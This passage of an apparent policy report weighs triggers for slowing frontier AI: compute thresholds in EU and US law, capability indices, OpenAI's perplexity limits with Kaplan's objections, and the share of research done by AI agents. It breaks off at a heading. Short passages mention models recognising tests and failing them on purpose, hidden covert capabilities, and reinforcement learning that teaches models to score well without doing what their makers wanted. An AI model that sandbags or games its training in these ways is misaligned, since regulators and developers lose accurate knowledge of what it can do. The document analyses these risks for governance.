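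AI companies used to publish much more than they do now. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which sets out IFP's case for openness, recounts that OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how capabilities grow with compute and data. But the companies had less to lose then, and today a published method would also help developers in countries that have no cap.

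### Trade secrets and private conversations

Companies most want to protect the same records that make an audit convincing. The log would hold the code and data behind every experiment, and a competitor could use even a list of job sizes to work out which ideas had received a large investment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as the location and capacity of data centres can reveal strategic information.

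The disclosures reduce this risk by giving the public far less than the auditor sees. But the auditor would still hold the secrets of several competing companies, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Outsiders would also have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor doesn't depend on the company for future business.

Hospitals, banks and law firms may use AI services on the condition that the provider keeps none of their text. The log would then contain the amount of text but no transcript, so the auditor couldn't read what the model had been asked to do. In Larsen and Dean's example, other service to customers takes 51 per cent of compute after the reallocation. If a fifth of that were provided on this condition, the auditor would have no transcripts for about 10 per cent of the company's compute, which is two thirds of a 15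 per cent cap.

A company could give up these promises, but it would lose customers who have good reasons to want them. Confidential computing might let an approved program classify the text without anyone reading it, but the auditor would have to trust the program's classifications, including those of conversations designed to mislead it.

### From companies to rival states

A government that audits companies on its own territory can demand documents and punish false statements, and employees who know about hidden compute can report it. Neither the United States nor China has such powers inside the other country, where the government itself might be running a hidden data centre.

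Totals that would satisfy a domestic regulator would not be enough in that situation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, reveals too little to guard against secret development by a state. The shares in a compute disclosure would therefore also reveal too little. Each side would want evidence about individual computations, from equipment the other side couldn't have tampered with.

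Both sides would need to check such equipment for secret backdoors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rivals could also jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive work. Experts disagree sharply about a more advanced option, building verification into chips. The most optimistic told the Board that a version useful between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach large-scale production, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

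In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is fairly hopeful that verification between states can work for some purposes, and thinks research now could make it cheaper and less of a threat to security. Harack expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Military computing also complicates a cap on computing power, because if it were exempt, each side would suspect the other of using the exemption to hide forbidden work.

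Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that it is possible to check compliance with rules on AI development, though the firm builds hardware for this purpose. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that taking several days to detect a violation could be too slow if AI were improving itself very rapidly, and that a cheating state could set millions of capable AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Today's prototypes have not been tested against anything nearly that difficult.

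For now, states can verify crude limits more easily than precise ones. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveys the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. Like IFP, he expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Domestic audits could give engineers and inspectors practice with more precise tools, but if an American company passes one, that will do little to convince the Chinese government.

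## Is training compute a good trigger?

Even if auditors could measure a company's training compute exactly, governments would still have to decide how good a guide it is to a model's danger. Several laws already use it as a rough guide.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A dense language model uses all its parameters, the adjustable numbers from which it is built, on every token (a word or fragment of a word) that it reads. For such a model, the standard estimate is

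training compute in FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

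A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

If 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 8 × 10^18 a second and finish the run in three million seconds, or about 35 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $33 million. These figures are close to those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, and Anthropic put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

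The formula ignores some details of a model's design, but these rarely matter much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more careful calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the formula.

A regulator can check a calculation of training compute against an estimate based on the number of chips and how long they ran. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both figures so that regulators can question any large gap.

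### The lines already in law

The 200-billion-parameter model would cross the European Union's line on the fifteenth day of training. It would finish at about a quarter of California's.

| Rule | Line | Status | What applies above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | In force | The law presumes systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
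| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Rescinded in January 2025 | The developer had to notify the government, describe its security and share safety test results |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Safety and transparency duties, with more for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety and reporting duties |

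Crossing the European threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model just as capable. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, which doesn't require repeating the full legislative process.

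The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The threshold has mattered more since 2 August, when the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

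The American thresholds are higher and are used alongside other tests. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that the 2023 order also had a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. They also report that SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess the law's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

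Nobody has published a complete count of the models above each threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and could not rule out another 22. It put only two of the 33 above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. The numbers must be considerably higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative case and 80 in its aggressive case) and over 200 by 2030.

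These counts are uncertain because companies often don't disclose training compute. Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from a model's test scores, but when it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could not enforce a threshold using estimates that imprecise. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

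### Why start with compute?

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look. They start from scaling laws, the observed tendency of a model's prediction errors to shrink steadily as its training compute grows. Models that make fewer errors can usually do more, and more capable models can do more harm.

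Training compute predicts individual skills much less reliably than overall performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. An official who knew only the training compute could have guessed that a larger model would be better overall, but not that its arithmetic would improve so sharply.

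Compute has practical advantages that make up for some of this. A developer can calculate it from its plans before training starts, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a model to test. Outsiders can check it without learning how the model works. A compute trigger also spares small developers, such as university laboratories, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at the $2 price used above.

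Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates and capability tests better guides to danger but much harder to obtain, and would use them after the compute filter. A developer above the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Heim and Koessler would also allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. The European Commission takes a similar view in its 2025 guidelines, where it calls training compute the most suitable measure at present but an imperfect one, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*.

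False alarms from such a filter do fairly little harm. Misses are more serious, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine a dangerous model below the threshold. The value of compute as a trigger therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous models it would miss.

### The same capability for less compute

Researchers disagree widely about how fast better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which they call gains in algorithmic efficiency:

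- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which is about 2.7-fold a year.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.
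- In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at the figure in its title by tracking the least compute that any model needed to match an earlier one.

Ho's range is the most useful here because it covers all stages of training and reflects the uncertainty. The table shows how much compute a developer would need two years later to match the capability of the 200-billion-parameter model, and how many of today's chips could do that training in 35 days.

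| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 5,000 |
| 10-fold | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 200 |
| 50-fold | about 10^22 FLOP | 8 |

In all three cases, a new model with the same capability would fall below the European line, in under five months at Ho's best guess. After two years, it would also be well below the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. In the last row, the developer could train the model on a machine small enough to fall outside even their rule on monitored facilities.

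Small developers may not catch up quite so fast. Ho suspects that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that work best at large scale. In one experiment, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If other innovations behave the same way, a developer with 200 chips gains less from them than one with 20,000. However, these experiments used far less compute than modern training runs.

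Developers also differ in how much compute they need to reach a given capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold. A compute threshold that catches an average developer's dangerous model could therefore miss an unusually efficient developer's.

How much these efficiency gains matter depends on the purpose of the threshold. If a government wants to examine every model that could help someone build a weapon, it has to keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If it wants to see new capabilities when they first appear, efficiency is much less of a problem, because the leading companies have mostly used the savings to train more capable models rather than to spend less. Erben and colleagues point out that the EU has not clearly chosen between these aims.

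### Training that the formula undercounts

When the first thresholds appeared, nearly all training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler suggested counting only that stage, since later stages usually added about 1 per cent, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew of. But they also cited estimates that later improvements could help as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold.

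Reinforcement learning has since made the later stages of training much bigger. Most of its compute can go into producing attempts at a task rather than learning from them. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it.

Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and then learns from the best trillion. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and learning takes six, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that applied the formula only to the text the model learned from would leave out more than three quarters of the compute used in this stage.

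Erben and colleagues would count the attempts, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and another developer couldn't easily reuse them. But they would let developers leave smaller items out of detailed tracking if these add up to less than 20 per cent of the total. DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute on the later training that taught it to reason. That training made the model famous, yet its share of compute was roughly at the exemption's limit, although officials could still ask for the details.

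The American compute thresholds may miss some leading models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4.5 used roughly 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2025, was below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California uses to define a frontier model. Epoch AI did expect GPT-6 to use more training compute.

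Combined models also complicate the counting of training compute. If a developer merges separately trained models into a single set of parameters, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute used for each. But if it combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token, they would by default count 10^25 rather than 10^26, because reusing models in this way may not add much capability. They admit that a company could exploit this default to hide compute, but they see no evidence so far that any has.

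### Compute spent after training

A trained model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the European, American and British thresholds all ignore the compute used this way. As an illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 FLOP of training in a model that works longer on each answer.

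By this formula, our 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to write a token. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single chip could do in under three hours. That is about one six-millionth of the training compute, so anyone who can use the model can put this much compute into one important task.

A company automating its research would do it on a much larger scale. If the 20,000 chips that trained the model spent another 35 days running it, the model could generate up to 60 trillion tokens of code, plans and analysis, three times as many as it was trained on. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the real figure would be lower. None of this work would bring the model closer to a legal compute threshold unless the developer used the output to train it further.

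### Copying a larger model and splitting a run

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could make a close copy of the 200-billion-parameter model with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. However, DistilBERT was a small, specialised system, and the ratio may not hold for today's models.

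New York's law addresses this directly by also covering models distilled from a model above its threshold. European law is less clear. Its preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic data towards the total, but Erben and colleagues would generally leave it out, because a developer can reuse such data and an auditor can rarely tell which model produced it.

A distilled model needs a teacher model, so a compute threshold can still catch the first model with a new capability, but it won't catch copies later distilled from it with less compute.

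Splitting a training run across several sites makes it harder to notice but doesn't change its total compute, so it doesn't avoid the legal threshold. Developers can already train some models this way. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on computers around the world.

### Hooker's critique, two years on

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. In Ansari's summary, Hooker's critique is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Hooker also objected that thresholds don't account for how people use a model after training, and thought they might soon be obsolete.

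Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds are for. The EU and the United States mostly used compute to decide which models to examine, and a filter like that doesn't have to measure risk precisely. This is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't help with models that the filter misses.

Events have mostly supported Hooker's concern that a training-compute trigger would miss capable models. Models that reason at length became standard within about a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

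However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that training compute still explains most of the progress at the frontier. Over the period it covers, frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while efficiency gains shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. Technical progress made the largest difference among smaller models. This suggests that a compute threshold is still a reasonable way to identify the leading models, though it is becoming less reliable for finding all the dangerous ones.

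Lawmakers have kept using compute anyway. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill, SB 1047, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as larger ones. A year later, California enacted SB 53 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. In the new law, lawmakers acknowledged that smaller models may also pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may be necessary.

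### Where to move the line

If governments lowered the threshold to keep up with rising efficiency, they would have to examine hundreds of models, most of them harmless. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to fall to 10^23 after two years to keep covering models of the same capability. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

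It would also have to guess the rate. At a twofold yearly gain, the line should fall only to 2.5 × 10^24, and at fiftyfold it should fall to 4 × 10^21. Instead of guessing, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel adjust the line whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This is sensible, but the panel would act only after someone had trained such a model.

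Heim and Koessler note that a government should raise the compute threshold, rather than lower it, if models just above it turn out to be harmless. The government might also raise it if society has learned to cope with what those models can do.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would rise automatically as runs grow. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the largest known run, to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of models to examine would stay manageable, since Epoch AI's middle projection is that only about 11 notable models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run by 2030.

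As an immediate step, Erben and colleagues propose raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. The reviews are essential because, if Epoch AI's projection is right, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would already cover more than 10 to 20 models by the start of 2027.

When a threshold is set relative to the largest training run, a company that trains an enormous model raises the threshold for its competitors, whose own models are no safer than before. Erben and colleagues suggest a threshold that follows the general trend in frontier compute as a more robust alternative, which would also help if the largest run were secret. But like any threshold that rises with the frontier, it would soon stop covering models with today's capabilities, however dangerous those are.

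A third remedy is to base the trigger on a developer's total spending on computing. Existing laws do this only partly. New York counts the cost of training one model, and California's revenue test adds duties for developers that already have a model above 10^26 operations. Revenue is a poor measure of spending, because a new company with rich investors and few customers can train a very large model.

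A threshold on a company's yearly compute spending fits automated AI research much better than a limit on single models does. For example, a law covering every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI research and training would apply whether the compute went to pre-training, reinforcement learning, distillation or AI systems doing research. Companies couldn't avoid it by stopping a training run early, a step that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear could leave models more error-prone, or by training several models just below a limit.

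However, a company could spend $900 million, enough for six runs of 10^26 FLOP at the prices above, and remain exempt. The same money also buys more compute each year as chips improve. Auditors would have to separate spending on research from spending on serving customers, a distinction that already causes difficulty in compute disclosures. Annual spending also doesn't show when a particular model becomes dangerous.

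The choices look quite different when applied to the 200-billion-parameter model and to a new model that matches it two years later, assuming that efficiency improves tenfold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold:

| Threshold | Covers the model today? | Covers its equal in two years? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| 10^25 FLOP, lowered tenfold each year | Yes | Yes, along with hundreds of other models |
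| A tenth of the largest known run | No | No |
| $1 billion a year in research and training compute | Only if a big spender trains it | Only if a big spender trains it |

A spending threshold is best for deciding which companies to monitor continuously, and a threshold that moves with the frontier is best for deciding which of their new models to test first. A government could use both without burdening small developers. But neither would catch a small company that matches today's model with 200 chips, and a threshold low enough to catch it would cover much of the industry.

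## Which other signs of danger could serve as triggers?

Instead of training compute, which is an input, a trigger could depend on an output, such as a model's abilities, its behaviour or the share of its developer's research that it does. A developer will usually want a low reading if a high one would lead to restrictions, so a good indicator has to be hard to game as well as accurate.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

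Tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a practice network, are the most direct indicator available because they measure the danger itself or a close substitute for it. Karnofsky's tripwires depend on these tests.

By August 2026, some of the substitute tests were no longer reassuring. IFP cites research in which models already on the market designed working viral genomes and clearly beat human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. Passing such tests doesn't show whether an amateur could build a weapon with the same model, so finding out requires slower, more expensive trials.

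These tests can pick out a narrow skill, such as hacking, in a model that is otherwise unremarkable. They miss any ability that nobody thought to test, and they may miss abilities that a model conceals, for example by recognising a test and failing it on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

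A developer can also get a low reading by testing too little. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 2 per cent of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will almost always record a failure, but the chance of at least one success is 18 per cent with ten attempts and 87 per cent with a hundred. Real attackers can keep trying, so the trigger has to specify how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use.

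### General capability scores

A general capability score combines the results of many tests into one number. The best known is described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which in its simplest form predicts a model's result on a test as

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 per cent. If a(C − D) rises to 1, the prediction is 73 per cent, and at 2 it is 88 per cent. Statisticians estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, so they can compare models that never took the same tests.

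In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scores about 119.

Epoch AI's capabilities index rises when models improve, whether or not the improvement comes from more training compute. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, although OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5. A trigger set at 145 would have caught GPT-5, which may fall below California's compute threshold.

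The scores are less precise than they look. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154, with an error range of 152 to 158. If a law had set a trigger at 155, no model's best estimate would have reached it, but the error ranges of the top three models would have included it. Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported 166 for that model, and Epoch AI later gave it 169, so a revision to the statistics would have set off a trigger at 168.

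It is also unclear what a high score means outside the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. Anyone using the index to detect when AI can replace researchers might therefore get a false alarm.

A model's overall score can also hide a dangerous strength. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, but Lee's separate scores put it at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. The software score is probably a better guide than the overall score to a model's ability to hack or automate AI research.

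*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outline of the version Anthropic uses in its safety evaluations, explains that any subset of the tests is enough to estimate a score. A company that wanted to stay below a trigger could therefore publish results only from tests its model does badly on. To prevent this, outsiders would have to choose and run the tests.

### Perplexity

OpenAI prefers a measure that doesn't depend on choosing tests. In pre-training, a language model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

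log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Lower is better.

Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Its log-perplexity is (0.22 + 1.61) / 2 = 0.92, and its perplexity is 2.5, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options. If a better model raises the second probability to 0.31, log-perplexity falls to 0.70 and perplexity to about 2.

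That is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to the models OpenAI expects next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's readings on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones. The last two columns follow from the first if the logarithm is the natural one:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
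|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Perplexity has several advantages as an indicator. It improves with better algorithms and data as well as with more compute, which addresses the main complaint against compute thresholds. Developers can measure it as soon as pre-training ends, before the model is trained to act as an assistant, so it could give earlier warning than any test on a finished model. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has stayed useful while many tests became obsolete.

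But nobody knows which abilities will appear at which level. Pachocki doesn't know what the next window will bring, and says developers may not be testing for it today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same complaint about the levels already reached. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution based on extrapolation, much like a compute threshold.

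Sudden changes in the readings are also hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

AI that speeds up its own development could cause such a break, but so could a company catching up after a setback. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, a trigger based on the rate of improvement would have fired even though OpenAI was only catching up. Epoch AI's index doesn't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s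 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could keep better prediction from showing up in the index.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

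On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman built on this idea with a broader proposal for a series of limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

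This is conditional pacing with a series of triggers. However, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, an agreement wouldn't yet oblige anyone to do anything.

Perplexity readings aren't comparable between companies. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and Anthropic uses a codebase of its own. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, its log-perplexity on that word is 1.39. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its log-perplexity per token is 0.69, even though it predicted the whole word equally well.

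Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. They are right that it's easy, since one can divide by characters instead of tokens. But inspectors would still need a common text to test on, preferably one that developers couldn't see beforehand.

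### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He also agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

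The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, compare loss with Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models learned to reason at length in that time.

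Kaplan also objects that developers can shift a model's perplexity by changing how they train it or format the test. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A company under a limit would have reason to look for subtler tricks like this. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, though easy to worsen deliberately on a known set of texts.

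Third, a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way may learn to score well without doing what its makers wanted. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, as they could under a limit on large training runs.

Ivanov offers some independent evidence on the first objection. Across 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 index points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A perplexity cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range of about a third to three quarters of the old speed. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies to the leading companies, especially if a cap made them put everything into later training. Still, a cap that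 could remove up to half of the progress is worth including in a set of measures.

Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan's post, unlike OpenAI's two essays, provides for outside evaluators embedded in the companies. Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but these objections rest on published figures. The case of o3 alone shows that perplexity can't be the only trigger, and it would work better as an early warning that starts closer testing.

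### How much research AI can do alone

Kaplan's third measure is the most closely tied to the danger in the July letter. A simple version is the share of research tasks that AI agents complete without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

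This indicator could reveal a speed-up before any new model appears in public. But a percentage of completed tasks gives little weight to choosing which experiments to run, which may take a person ten minutes and decide the next six months of work. The result also depends on which tasks people hand over. With these success rates, the same AI would average 68 per cent if a company gave its agents four monitoring tasks for every serving task, and 36 per cent if the proportions were reversed. A company could also have an employee make one trivial correction to each task, so that hardly any counted as unaided.

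What percentage should set off the trigger? A rough guide is to suppose that AI did a share s of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed. Research would then go at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. That gives a factor of 1.9 at 46 per cent, 5 at 80 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent, so most of the potential acceleration comes late. OpenAI's figure isn't quite s, because it covers only tasks of one length that staff chose to delegate, and a shortage of compute would slow everything down further.

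A threshold of 50 per cent would be too low for anything beyond extra reporting. If the odds of success keep growing as they did between March and October, the reading would pass 50 per cent almost at once, 80 per cent in about September 2027 and 90 per cent in early 2028. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that a trigger at 90 per cent would leave little time before the full automation that OpenAI and Anthropic expect by 2028. A trigger at about 80 per cent seems sensible for starting an outside review. A second trigger should use tasks that take a person a week or more, because an agent could complete every four-hour task and still need people to plan the work.

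Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this risk, which it updated in its August report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. If an assessor with that much access can't tell whether a trigger has been met, the trigger isn't worded precisely enough to start a procedure automatically.

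Regulators could instead look for faster progress in general capability, which automated research is expected to produce. But other things produce it too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's recent acceleration may therefore be the same one-off gain arriving later.

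### Serious incidents

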